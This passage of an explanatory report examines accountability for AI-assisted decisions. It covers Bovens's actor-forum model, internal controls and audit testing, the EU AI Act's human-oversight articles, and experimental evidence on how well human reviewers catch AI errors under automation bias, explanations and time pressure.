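# Accountability for AI-assisted decisions under time pressure and automation

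## What does accountability for an AI-assisted decision require?

An AI-assisted decision is one in which an organisation uses an AI system's output to decide about a person or an action, whether or not a human gives final approval. Insurers make such decisions about claims, employers about job applicants, public agencies about benefits, hospitals about diagnoses and banks about transactions. Accountability for these decisions is a relationship in which one party must explain and justify its conduct to another, which can question it, judge it and impose consequences. Organisations also rely on governance controls, which are rules, steps or mechanisms that prevent, detect or correct bad decisions. The best known is human review, in which a person checks an AI output before or after it takes effect.

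In a hypothetical case, a pipe leaks under a kitchen floor and the householder claims for the damage. The insurer's software processes the claim form, the photographs and the policy, and recommends refusal because the policy excludes leaks that develop gradually. One of the insurer's claims handlers opens the file and approves the refusal. The householder is sure that the pipe burst overnight, and complains. The refusal is now a contested outcome, meaning a decision that the affected person, a court, a regulator or the public challenges.

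The handler may owe an explanation to a team leader, the insurer to the householder and perhaps to a regulator or a court, and the software vendor to the insurer. An explanation that satisfies the team leader may be useless to the householder.

### An actor, a forum and consequences

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens, a professor of public administration at Utrecht, defines accountability narrowly enough to test a case like this one. He was writing about the European Union, whose critics complained of "accountability deficits" but used the word in many different senses. For Bovens, accountability is a relationship between an actor and a forum in which the actor must explain and justify its conduct. The forum can question the actor and judge the answers, and its judgement may have consequences for the actor.

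The actor here is the insurer, the handler, or both. It cannot be the software, because Bovens defines an actor as a person or an organisation, and software cannot owe anyone a justification or lose anything when the justification fails. The software's output is part of the conduct that the insurer has to explain.

The forum is harder to identify. The householder can ask questions and form a judgement, but she can do little to the insurer except switch to another, unless she can take the dispute to someone with more power, such as an ombudsman or a court. Bovens has a similar doubt about client panels and interest groups, which often have no power to judge or sanction. Accountability also requires an obligation to explain, so an insurer that publishes a statement about its use of AI at a time and in terms it chooses has not given an account to anybody.

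Explaining and justifying a decision takes more than reporting what happened. "The system recommended refusal and a colleague approved it" may be accurate, but it doesn't justify the refusal. A justification would include the exclusion, the evidence that the leak was gradual, and the reason for preferring that evidence to the householder's account. It would also have to cover how the insurer set up the process, including how many files it gives each handler.

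The claimant then asks whether the handler looked at the photographs, whether she could have paid the claim on her own authority, and which version of the software ran that day. The insurer can answer only if it kept a decision record, which documents a single decision: the inputs, the system version, the output, and what the reviewer saw and did, when, and why. Without that record, the insurer can only describe how it usually handles claims, which doesn't answer the claimant's questions.

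The forum might judge that the refusal was unfair, and the consequences might range from paying the claim to a fine. Scholars disagree about whether consequences belong in the definition, since some think that reporting, justifying and debating are enough. Bovens includes them because the possibility of sanctions, even if none are imposed, separates being held to account from merely supplying information. He prefers the word "consequences" to "sanctions" because ombudsmen in many countries have no formal power to sanction but still obtain redress for people.

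A forum that faces an organisation must also choose whom to call to account. Bovens describes four strategies. The forum can treat the organisation as a single actor, as courts and regulators often do. It can start with the person at the top and let each manager question the next one down. It can hold any member answerable for the whole, which Bovens finds hard to reconcile with ordinary moral and legal practice. Or it can judge each individual by his or her own contribution. Only the first is practical for the householder, because she has no way of knowing who configured the software. Bovens considers the individual strategy the most morally adequate, and it would be the fairest to the handler, but it works only if somebody can find out what each person did.

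Bovens's examples are public bodies, whereas a private insurer does not answer to a parliament. Its obligations come from the insurance contract, regulation and the courts. Bovens's definition still applies because it describes a relationship and does not depend on who the parties are. The problem Bovens calls "many eyes" also applies, since different forums want different information and apply different criteria. An internal auditor may be satisfied with a complete set of approvals, while a court will ask whether the policy allowed the refusal.

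### Responsibility, liability and transparency

According to *Accountability (Principle 1.5)*, one of the OECD's AI principles, responsibility can mean a causal link between an actor and an outcome. In this sense, the handler who approved the refusal is responsible even if nobody ever asks her about it. Liability refers to the adverse legal implications of an act or omission, such as a court order against the insurer. Transparency makes information available. Bovens treats it as a precondition of accountability but does not equate it with accountability, because publishing information does not guarantee that any particular forum will scrutinise it.

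The OECD uses "accountability" more loosely than Bovens does. Its use covers the expectation that organisations will keep their AI systems working properly and be able to demonstrate it, for example through documentation. In *Two Concepts of Accountability*, Bovens separates accountability as a virtue, a quality for which people praise an organisation, from accountability as a mechanism, an arrangement through which a forum can hold an actor to account. An insurer that advertises "accountable AI" is claiming the virtue, but the householder needs a forum that can hold the insurer to account.

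### The common controls

Accountability in Bovens's sense concerns past conduct. Control is broader and also includes orders, limits and rules that apply in advance. In practice, an organisation that expects to be questioned later has a reason to take care now, and its controls produce much of the evidence it will need to answer those questions.

Accountants have thought about internal controls for longer than AI developers have, and their terms apply well to AI. *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI (GenAI)* (2026) was published by COSO, a committee sponsored by five American accounting and auditing associations. It gives insurance claims as an example of the high-volume work that companies automate. It advises treating AI outputs as assertions that need validation, and giving every tool a named owner who has the authority to change it and is accountable for the results.

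Controls are usually classified by when they act. *Design, implement and evaluate your controls*, a guide from the VMIA, the state government insurer in Victoria, Australia, defines preventive controls as those that make a bad event less likely. Detective controls pick up signs that the event has happened or that the risk is changing, and corrective controls reduce the damage afterwards. The table applies these definitions to the insurance case.

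| Control | In the insurance case | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Human review before the decision | The handler checks the recommendation before the letter goes out | Preventive |
| Human review after the decision | A senior handler rechecks a sample of refusals | Detective |
| Approval limit | The handler decides claims up to a fixed sum; a manager decides larger ones | Preventive |
| Escalation | The handler passes a doubtful file to a specialist | Preventive |
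| Logging | The system stores inputs, outputs and the handler's actions, with times | Detective, if someone examines the log |
| Monitoring | An analyst tracks the refusal rate and investigates a sudden rise | Detective |
| Stop mechanism | A manager switches the software off after finding a fault | Corrective |
| Appeal | Another employee reconsiders the refusal and can reverse it | Corrective |

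A control can fit more than one label. Switching the software off limits the harm from a known fault and also prevents the next wrong refusal. A successful appeal corrects one decision, and a cluster of successful appeals may be the first sign of a fault in the software. Detection achieves little alone. The University of Exeter's *Risk and control types* notes that detective controls require corrective ones to follow them up. An analyst who spots a jump in refusals does not help the householder if there is nobody to report it to.

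The US Government Accountability Office's *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025) puts prevention first for federal agencies. There is a good case for this approach, because appeals help only the people who file them. A policyholder who believes the refusal letter and pays for a new floor herself won't appeal, even if the refusal was wrong.

Preventive controls also miss some errors, however. Accounting Today's *COSO releases guidance on internal controls for AI* reports that COSO suggests a confidence threshold, which requires a human to review data that the software extracts from a document with low confidence. This saves reviewers' time, but COSO also warns that generative AI can be confidently wrong. A threshold that relies on the system's own confidence will let those errors through.

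### Design effectiveness and operating effectiveness

Auditors test whether a control is well designed and, separately, whether it works in practice. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of American listed companies, includes both tests in its auditing standard *AS 2201*. To test design effectiveness, the auditor asks whether the control would meet its objective if people with the necessary authority and competence operated it as prescribed. To test operating effectiveness, the auditor checks whether the control runs as designed and whether the person running it has that authority and competence.

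Suppose the insurer's manual requires a handler to read the whole file and the policy, and write down her own reason, before approving a recommended refusal. When the insurer wrote this rule, each handler received 30 recommended refusals a day and needed about 15 minutes for each, or seven and a half hours in total. The rule passes the design test, because a competent handler who follows it and has the power to pay would notice that the photographs show a burst pipe.

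A year later the software processes more claims, and each handler receives 120 recommendations a day. Handlers still have seven and a half hours to review them, which now leaves less than four minutes for each one. They skim the software's summary, paste a standard sentence into the reason box and approve. The manual has not changed and every file carries an approval, yet the control fails the operating test. AS 2201 lists changes in the volume of transactions among the factors that affect the risk of a control.

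The handlers no longer provide meaningful human involvement (or "meaningful human intervention", as some regulators put it), which is review by someone with the authority, information, competence and time to change the outcome. Data protection rules on automated decisions give the phrase legal weight. The handlers still have the authority and competence, but they no longer have the time, and a handler who sees only a summary also lacks the information.

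AS 2201 ranks the tests an auditor could use to find this out by the strength of the evidence they ordinarily produce. From weakest to strongest, they are inquiry, observation, inspection of documents, and re-performance, in which the auditor carries out the control again. Inquiry alone is not enough to show that a control works. In this case, if the auditor asks the handlers whether they read the files, they will probably say yes. Inspection will show an approval on every file, though the times in the log might raise suspicion. To learn how many refusals were wrong, the auditor has to take a sample of files and decide them again.

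Re-performance also lets the auditor measure how well handlers review recommendations. Suppose the auditor checks 200 recommendations and finds that 20 were wrong. If the handlers rejected 5 of those 20, their catch rate (the share of wrong AI outputs that a reviewer detects) is 25 per cent. If they also rejected 9 of the 180 correct recommendations, their false override rate (the share of correct AI outputs that a reviewer wrongly rejects) is 5 per cent. Both figures are necessary because a handler who rejected every recommendation would have a perfect catch rate but would also reject every correct recommendation.

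The audit standard's tolerance for occasional deviations does not transfer so well to insurance claims. AS 2201 allows a control to count as effective despite such deviations because the auditor is looking for errors large enough to matter to the company's accounts. A review step that works in 98 cases out of 100 may satisfy the auditor, but each householder has only one claim, and the insurer still has to answer for the two cases in which the step fails.

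### A formal requirement: Articles 14 and 26 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk. It divides this work between the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market under its own name, and the deployer, the organisation that uses it.

The insurer in the example may fall outside both articles. Taylor Wessing, a law firm, lists risk assessment and pricing for life and health cover as the insurance uses in its summary of deployers' duties, and refusing a claim for a kitchen floor is neither. However, *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, contrasts a simple staff chatbot with systems that rank job applicants or route insurance claims. It recommends an approved note on why each system is or is not high-risk. Software that ranks job applicants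 is a safer example of a system that both articles cover.

*Article 14*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires the provider to design the ranking software so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use, either by building in oversight measures or by specifying measures for the employer to adopt. The recruiter who oversees the software must be able to understand what it can and cannot do, spot anomalies and interpret its output correctly. She must also be able to disregard or reverse any ranking, and to halt the system with a stop button or something similar. For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces at a distance, the deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with exceptions in policing, migration, border control and asylum.

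Article 14 also names automation bias, which generally means the tendency to follow an automated recommendation when other available evidence shows it is wrong. The article describes it as a possible tendency of "automatically relying or over-relying" on a system's output, and requires the provider to supply the system in a way that lets overseers "remain aware" of it. A warning in the training material might largely meet this modest requirement, but a recruiter can be fully aware of the bias and still approve every ranking. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation bias in the AI Act*, argue that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. The employer, not the software company, largely controls the context, including how many applications a recruiter must review in a given time.

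*Article 26*, also in the European Commission's text, sets out the employer's duties. The employer must use the system according to the instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must monitor the system, and if it has reason to think that using it as instructed presents a risk, it must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend use. It must keep the automatic logs it controls for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. An employer that deletes them after six months may have little evidence left if a rejected applicant brings a claim in the eighth month. The employer must also tell applicants that it is using the system on them, though what explanation they can demand is a separate matter.

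Article 26 comes closer than Article 14 to addressing operating effectiveness, and its requirement of "competence, training and authority" resembles the auditor's test. The "support" it also requires could arguably include enough time. But neither article sets a minimum catch rate or a maximum caseload, so an employer can produce the right documents without knowing whether its recruiters catch any errors. The IAPP reports that some teams offer only an organisational chart as evidence of human oversight.

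As of December 2026, neither article applies. The high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, in force since 27 July 2026. The technical standards that companies needed to show compliance were not ready, according to the law firm Cooley. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, which include recruitment software, and 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

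According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), stand-alone systems on the EU market before the December 2027 date come under the high-risk requirements only if someone substantially modifies them afterwards, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A private employer could therefore keep using ranking software that was on the market in 2026 into the 2030s without either article applying, as long as nobody substantially modifies it.

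## Do human reviewers catch the AI's mistakes?

Whether human review makes decisions more accurate depends on the AI's error rate (e), the reviewer's catch rate (h) and her false override rate (f). In a yes-or-no decision, rejecting one answer means choosing the other. Each wrong output that the reviewer rejects therefore becomes a right decision, and each correct output that she rejects becomes a wrong one. As a share of all decisions, review removes h·e errors and adds f·(1 − e). It improves accuracy only if

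h·e > f·(1 − e)

Suppose an AI system makes 1,000 recommendations and 50 are wrong. A reviewer who catches 60 per cent of the wrong ones fixes 30 errors. If she also rejects 10 per cent of the 950 correct ones, she creates 95 new errors, and the total rises from 50 to 115. If she catches the same share of wrong ones but rejects only 2 per cent of the correct ones, she creates 19 new errors, and the total falls from 50 to 39.

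The claims handlers in the earlier audit example corrected 5 wrong recommendations but made 9 correct ones wrong, which raised the number of errors from 20 to 24. The insurer would have made fewer mistakes if it had sent out the recommendations without review.

False overrides do so much damage because correct outputs usually far outnumber wrong ones. The better the AI, the fewer false overrides a reviewer can afford:

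| AI's error rate | Wrong outputs per 1,000 | Errors fixed at a 60% catch rate | Break-even false override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 200 | 120 | 15.0% |
| 10% | 100 | 60 | 6.7% |
| 5% | 50 | 30 | 3.2% |
| 1% | 10 | 6 | 0.6% |

A reviewer who was useful when the AI was wrong one time in five may do harm after the AI is upgraded, even if she works the same way. She may also become less careful. According to research described in Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, when errors are rare, reviewers spend their effort on outputs that are almost always right, and the pay needed to keep them checking rises sharply.

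The inequality weights all errors equally, but some are often worse than others. If the handler reviews only recommended refusals, the 30 errors she fixes are valid claims that the insurer would have refused, and the 95 she creates are invalid claims that it now pays. Review still does more good than harm if a wrongful refusal is more than 3.2 times as bad as a wrongful payment. The householder with the leaking pipe would probably say it is. The insurer may disagree, but it has to choose a ratio before it can tell whether its review step works.

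### Experiments with planted errors

Catch rates are hard to measure in ordinary work because nobody knows exactly which outputs were wrong, so researchers plant the errors themselves. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) gave each of 1,339 Greek schoolteachers a student's exercise that had already been marked 5 out of 10, with a list showing which of the five answers were correct. One version had four correct answers and deserved an 8, so the 5 was too harsh, while the other had only one correct answer and deserved a 2, so the 5 was too lenient. The researchers also randomly varied whether the 5 came from a colleague or an AI grader. Each teacher then gave their own mark.

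A teacher who left the 5 unchanged would be three points from the fair mark. When the 5 was too harsh, teachers' final marks were off by an average of 1.39 points if they thought a colleague had given it and 1.59 points if they thought an AI had, which is about 14 per cent more. After adjusting for the teachers' backgrounds, subjects and counties, the researchers estimated the difference at 0.30 points, or 22 per cent of the average error when teachers thought the 5 came from a colleague. When the 5 was too lenient, the average errors were 1.94 points for the colleague and 1.82 for the AI, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

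The label mattered in only one direction, and it was not the teachers' main problem. Whichever label they saw, their marks ended up about half to two-thirds as far from the fair mark as the original 5, even though they had the correct answers in front of them. People seem to stay too close to any starting mark, and somewhat closer when it is a harsh mark from an AI.

The paper's explanation for this is less secure. Teachers' perceptions of the grader's ability statistically account for about 73 per cent of the AI effect on harsh marks, and their perceptions of its responsibility for about 47 per cent. These estimates overlap, and the teachers answered the questions about both after they had graded. They rated the AI as less able than a colleague in both versions, which does not fit well with the idea that they deferred to its competence. The effect was clearest among teachers who were under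 51, had postgraduate degrees, taught humanities or felt confident with technology, although Goulas and colleagues warn against reading much into the differences between groups.

Reviewers can miss even the biggest errors, as Daniela Sele and Marina Chugunova found in an experiment they summarise in Oxford Law Blogs' *Putting a Human in the Loop*. In autumn 2021, 292 students at ETH Zurich used short personal profiles to predict how other people had done in a maths test. They could take advice from a statistical model or from other people. The researchers had matched the two sources so that their estimates were almost identical, and told participants that both were equally accurate on average.

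When participants could not adjust the advice, they chose the model 66 per cent of the time. Letting them adjust it raised that figure by seven percentage points and made them more confident in their predictions, but their adjustments reduced accuracy. They were less likely to adjust recommendations with large errors than those with small errors, and tended to make smaller changes when they did. They also adjusted the model's estimates less often than the nearly identical human ones.

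These students had no special knowledge of the people in the profiles and little to check an estimate against, whereas physicians listening to a heart have more evidence of their own. Neely (2026), in *A human in the loop is not a control*, reports a randomised study from *npj Digital Medicine* in which 48 physicians classified heart sounds with help from an AI. The researchers lowered the AI's reliability from 90 per cent to 60, then 50, and finally zero. The physicians' accuracy fell from about 81 per cent to about 58. Only 12.5 per cent volunteered that the system had deteriorated, and 37.5 per cent said so when the researchers asked directly.

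Every output in the last block was wrong, so a physician could be right only by rejecting it. The figure of 58 per cent is therefore also the share of the AI's mistakes that physicians caught. In the first block, the AI alone would have scored about 90 per cent, nine points more than the physicians who were using it, so they must have rejected at least a tenth of its correct answers.

In this experiment, human review lowered accuracy by nine points when the AI was working well and raised it by 58 points when the AI was always wrong. If the AI were always in one of these two states, review would improve overall accuracy only if the AI failed completely more than about 13 per cent of the time, and few organisations would keep a system that failed that often. This calculation relies heavily on one laboratory task, and Neely notes that 38 per cent of the participants were still in training and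 that real systems seldom fail so abruptly.

Some of the physicians had to form their own view before seeing the AI's answer, a common proposal for reducing automation bias. In the last block they did worse than the physicians who saw the AI's answer first, at 52 per cent against 65. But Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that physicians and laypeople in another experiment deferred more to an AI when they saw its answer first, as the theory of automation bias would suggest.

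Written work may be even harder to check. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study by Biro and colleagues in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients. They caught between a quarter and a third of the planted errors, whether these were false statements or important omissions. If an AI is wrong 5 per cent of the time and a reviewer catches 30 per cent of its errors, the reviewer would make a yes-or-no process worse by rejecting as few as 2 per cent of the correct outputs.

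### Rejecting good advice

Reviewers sometimes ignore an AI that is right, although automation bias gets most of the attention in law and policy. In *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis*, five cardiologists read 200 echocardiograms, half of them from patients with a severely narrowed aortic valve. The AI gave every severe case a high probability, though it also highlighted some moderate ones. The cardiologists' misdiagnosis rate for severe disease was 20.6 per cent without the AI and only slightly lower with it, though the AI helped them read faster and more consistently. Most of their mistakes involved a form of the disease in which one of the usual measurements looks less alarming, and these persisted even when the AI indicated the correct diagnosis.

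Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found something similar among professional radiologists. Giving them AI predictions did not improve their performance on average. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight. They also treated the AI's prediction and their own reading as independent evidence, when both may rest on the same image. If they do, agreement between them is weaker confirmation than agreement between independent sources.

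The same reviewer can trust an AI too much in some cases and too little in others. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) ran an online fact-checking experiment in which people responded too weakly to AI predictions overall, yet put in less effort when the AI was confident. Less effort makes sense if the AI is more accurate when it is confident, but COSO warns that generative AI can be confidently wrong. That warning applies to human reviewers as much as to automatic thresholds, because the cases they check less carefully will include some of the errors they are supposed to catch.

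Telling reviewers to be more sceptical or more trusting will therefore do little good. Greater scepticism makes them catch more wrong outputs (raising h) but also reject more right ones (raising f), while greater trust lowers both rates. Reviewers need a better way to tell right outputs from wrong ones.

### Do the AI's reasons help?

An explanation seems likely to help reviewers catch the AI's mistakes. If the software gives rust on the pipe as its reason for recommending refusal, the handler can check the photograph for rust.

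The experiments are mostly discouraging. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025), in *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, worked with MIT Solve, which runs funding competitions for social ventures. Their 228 participants screened 48 real entries to a health challenge and decided which were good enough to go forward. Each worked under two of three conditions: without AI, with a bare recommendation from OpenAI's GPT-4, or with the same recommendation plus written reasons. Only 72 participants were experts connected with MIT Solve, and most of the others were students. Participants worked under time pressure, with two and a half minutes per entry, but the limit was the same in every condition.

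When participants could not see GPT-4's recommendations, their decisions matched 54 per cent of them. Agreement rose to 73 per cent when participants saw the recommendations alone and 75 per cent when they also saw reasons. Most of the increase came when GPT-4 recommended rejection, where agreement rose from 38 per cent to about 60 without reasons and 65 with them. When it recommended a pass, agreement rose only from 78 per cent to 88, with or without reasons. Reasons had their largest effect on subjective criteria, such as whether an entry deserved an outside reader's time, where participants followed explained recommendations 12 percentage points more often than unexplained ones. Experts behaved much like the other participants.

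More agreement with the AI would be welcome if its recommendations were good. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025), in *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, reported that people made better decisions with AI recommendations than without them, whether or not the AI gave reasons. Adding reasons made people follow the recommendations more often but did not improve their decisions further. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, reports that in a newer version of the research, bare recommendations improved decisions but explained ones did not, and participants who read the reasons rejected more entries that an independent expert panel would have advanced. The two versions differ on whether explained recommendations are better than none, but in both, explanations brought no improvement over bare recommendations.

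Participants followed the AI most readily when it favoured rejection, and the Greek teachers deferred to it only when its mark was too low. Two experiments in very different settings don't establish a rule, but in both, the errors that reviewers let through were the ones that hurt the applicant or the student. Wrongly refusing an insurance claim is the same kind of error.

A language model's reasons may not help reviewers catch its mistakes. Lane and colleagues point out that GPT-4 generates its verdict and its reasons by the same process of predicting text, so the reasons are a plausible case for the verdict and not a record of how the model reached it. A reviewer who finds the reasons persuasive has therefore learned little about whether they are true. The mouse-tracking data partly fit this account. When the AI recommended rejection on factual grounds, participants who clicked around the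 entry more were more likely to overrule it, especially if the AI had given reasons they could check. But the clicking may not have caused the overruling, since people who already doubted a recommendation had more cause to look.

More technical explanations have their own difficulties. In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues asked 200 people online to judge whether each of twelve cars was worth more than $15,000. Participants made a first guess, saw the AI's answer and then decided. About half also saw an explanation of which features of the car pushed the AI's estimate up or down. The researchers had altered the data so that the AI was right only half the time.

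Over the twelve tasks, participants switched from a correct answer to the AI's wrong one about once on average, and from a wrong answer to the AI's correct one only 0.6 times, so the advice made them less accurate overall. With trust and responsibility held constant, people who found the AI more transparent made fewer harmful switches (from correct to wrong). But they also thought the AI more competent and held it more responsible for the result, and both beliefs were associated with more harmful switches. The increase associated with these beliefs was larger than the decrease associated with transparency itself.

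The researchers assigned explanations at random, but they could not assign how transparent the AI felt to people, so the later steps in the chain are correlations. The direct correlation between seeing an explanation and following wrong advice was 0.105, too weak to distinguish from chance in a sample of 200. The experiment supports the view that transparency can create misplaced trust, but it doesn't show that the explanations themselves caused more mistakes.

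Explanations can also prompt people to overrule the AI for bad reasons. Texas McCombs' *When Should Humans Override AI?* describes an experiment in which people checked an AI system's guesses about whether the subject of a biography was a teacher or a professor. They overrode it 4.5 percentage points more often when the explanation highlighted words such as "he" and "she", because they suspected gender bias. These overrides were no more accurate than the others. In a lending experiment by Alex Chan, described by the Harvard Business School AI Institute, participants wanted the AI's predictions but avoided its explanations when their financial incentives clashed with fairness.

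Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, reviewed 35 studies with 19,774 participants. They concluded that explanations often fail to improve accuracy or reduce automation bias, although they may make a system more acceptable. More effort spent on verification did reduce misplaced reliance. This suggests testing whether the explanation on the handler's screen makes the evidence easier to check or gives her a reason not to check it.

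### Green's case against human oversight policies

Laws and guidelines nevertheless continue to rely on human reviewers. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) collected 41 policy documents from around the world that require or recommend human oversight of public-sector algorithms. Twenty, all laws or bills, restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means. Others set a higher standard, such as the "meaningful human review" that Washington State requires for some uses of facial recognition. Few of the documents cite evidence that people can provide the oversight described, and those that discuss the evidence tend to raise doubts.

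Green argues that most research suggests people cannot reliably perform the oversight that these policies assign to them. When governments adopt the policies anyway, Green argues, an agency can answer objections to a faulty or unfair algorithm by pointing to the official who makes the final decision. This creates what Green calls a false sense of security, because the algorithm looks safe enough to use even though nobody has fixed it. When it does harm, the agency and the vendor can blame the official.

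Green proposes instead that institutions justify using an algorithm before they adopt it. An agency would have to explain in writing why an algorithm suits the decision at all, and produce evidence that its form of human oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could not go ahead without approval. Green objects to using a person's presence as a substitute for evidence, but does not want to remove people from decisions.

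Policy has not moved far in this direction. BMJ Future Health reported in May 2026 that the US Food and Drug Administration, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review and approve AI outputs before anyone acts on them.

Green's empirical claim would be weaker if people and AI together regularly did better than either alone. Good evidence shows that AI can help people. Knowable Magazine's *AI won't replace radiologists but will change their jobs* cites an analysis of 43 clinical trials in which AI-assisted colonoscopies revealed more polyps than conventional ones. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people checked whether court cases met the requirements for a default judgment, which a court can give when the defendant does not respond. Those with an AI assistant that supplied citations were faster and 5.3 percentage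 points more accurate than those without it. In one category of serious error, correct rejections rose by 33 points. Reviewers can use citations to see where to look, which may be why this assistant helped when fluent reasons for rejecting a health venture did not.

But these comparisons are between people with AI and people without it. Green's critics also need to compare people with AI to the AI alone, because a requirement for human oversight assumes that the person adds something to the machine. A colonoscopy needs a doctor in any case, but software could issue a default judgment or decide an insurance claim by itself. For those decisions, showing that people do better with AI than without it doesn't show that a human reviewer improves on the software.

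The radiology experiment by Agarwal and colleagues comes closest to showing how a reviewer could catch the AI's mistakes. Radiologists did better when they had contextual information about the patient, which the AI lacked. In principle they could combine that information with the AI's reading of the image, but in practice they did so badly. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless people can correct their errors in combining the two, each case should go either to a human or to the AI, and only rarely to a human with AI assistance. That supports keeping people in the process, but to decide some cases themselves rather than to review the AI's output, as most oversight policies require.

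Findings are more optimistic for review that can stop a process altogether. *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (2026) argues that human oversight makes AI-assisted social science reliable. Its evaluation of 280 research runs counted it as a success when a human investigator refused to approve a study because of a design flaw, since the unreliable result went no further. This is a fair way to judge whether review contains errors, but judging whether the review was worth having would also require counting the sound studies that investigators held back. Delay also matters in settings such as insurance, where a claimant may not be able to wait while a cautious reviewer holds the file.

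Green's first step therefore holds, with qualifications. People do catch errors, sometimes more than half of them, and they can add knowledge that the system lacks, but they don't do so reliably enough for an organisation to assume that its reviewers improve decisions. The second step needs evidence that agencies would have faced harder questions about their algorithms if they had not been able to point to a human reviewer. That is plausible, but it is a claim about politics and institutions, which experiments measuring catch rates cannot settle.

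### What the laboratory leaves out

Professionals at work differ from experimental participants in ways that could raise or lower their catch rates. Every mark in the Greek experiment was wrong, as was half the advice about cars. A claims handler may go through 20 files before she finds an error, and a person who expects to find nothing may stop looking. But she also sees the same system every day and can learn where it goes wrong. The experimental participants had less chance to learn this, because the Greek teachers marked only one exercise and the people who valued cars never found out whether they had been right.

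Experimental tasks also fix the information in advance. A handler who doubts a refusal can telephone the householder or send a surveyor, but a participant can only accept or reject what is on the screen. The list of correct answers made the teachers' task easier than real grading. Goulas and colleagues acknowledge that the ambiguity, fatigue and time pressure of real work might make teachers either rely on the AI more or judge more independently.

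The stakes also differ. The Greek teachers' reward was a 50-cent donation to charity. Matschak and colleagues cite earlier research in which people who expected to justify their decisions considered the evidence more carefully. A handler who may face an ombudsman has a better reason to read the file than someone pricing cars for a survey. But if she expects to justify only her departures from the recommendation, because her manager questions only those, her safest course is to follow it.

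Professional training alone seems to offer less protection against AI errors than one would hope. Digital Health Insights describes experiments led by the psychologist Aranzazu Viñas in which an AI sorted patients by how sensitive they were to a treatment. Doctors kept believing the treatment had an effect when the results they saw showed none, and they were no better than laypeople at spotting the AI's classification errors.

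It is harder to study what people do when nobody has planted an error, but some organisations have looked. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) reports workshops in which participants with relevant expertise had to oversee an AI that graded student tests. Most began by grading all the tests themselves and comparing marks. This is probably the surest way to find errors, but it removes most of the reason for having the AI. Some groups then proposed checking only the tests where they expected the AI to do badly, such as those with full marks, no marks or unusual answers. That saves time but misses errors in tests that look ordinary.

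*Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide* (2026) followed five reviewers inside a company as they checked AI-generated video advertisements. Another AI system flagged possible faults, which the reviewers accepted or rejected. They accepted 75 per cent of its findings about the product. However, only 46 per cent of the faults the system flagged (a precision of 0.46) matched faults that people had marked without seeing its findings.

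Some of the extra acceptances may have been correct, because the findings could have drawn attention to real faults that unaided reviewers missed. The unaided labels were an imperfect standard, since one of the two reviewers who worked with the findings hidden marked far fewer scenes than the other. The insurer would have the same problem if two handlers looked at the photographs of the kitchen floor and disagreed about whether the leak was gradual. It could not calculate a catch rate until somebody decided which handler was right.

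## What does time pressure do to human review?

The MIT Solve experiment gave all its participants the same time limit, so it could not measure the limit's effect. A few researchers have measured this by setting the same task with different time limits, and their results agree less than one might expect.

### Experiments with a time limit

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) tested 28 pathology experts. Each expert estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. Laboratories need this figure because a genetic test can miss a mutation if the sample contains too little tumour. Two weeks later, the experts assessed the same images again with an AI's estimate on the screen. In both rounds, a ten-second countdown ran for half of the images.

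The AI was a working system that was accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on many of the others. The researchers measured how far it moved each expert:

reliance = |final − own| ÷ (|final − own| + |final − AI|)

Here "own" is the expert's estimate from the first round and "final" is her estimate with the AI's help. Suppose she first said 20 per cent and the AI's estimate is 40. If she stays at 20, her reliance is 0; if she adopts 40, it is 1; and if she settles on 30, it is 0.5. Average reliance was 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it. The difference is statistically significant but small. In this example, the countdown would move her final estimate from 29.6 to 30.8 per cent.

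The measure doesn't account for the direction of a change, so an expert who lowered an estimate from 20 to 10 after seeing the AI's 40 would score 0.25. It also counts ordinary inconsistency as reliance, since few people would give exactly the same estimate two weeks apart. However, a regression that does account for direction gave a similar result. Under the countdown, the weight of the AI's estimate rose from 0.41 to 0.48, and the weight of the expert's own estimate fell from 0.57 to 0.50.

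Experts did not follow the AI into error more often when they were hurried. Rosbach and colleagues counted the cases in which an expert had been on the right side of 25 per cent, the threshold for one kind of DNA sequencing, and then followed the AI to the wrong side. This happened in 19 of 280 estimates with the countdown and 19 of 280 without it, about 7 per cent each. The average error in these cases was larger with the countdown (27.8 percentage points) than without it (19.4). But the errors varied widely and there were only 19 cases in each condition, so the difference could be due to chance. Rosbach and colleagues report no statistical test of it.

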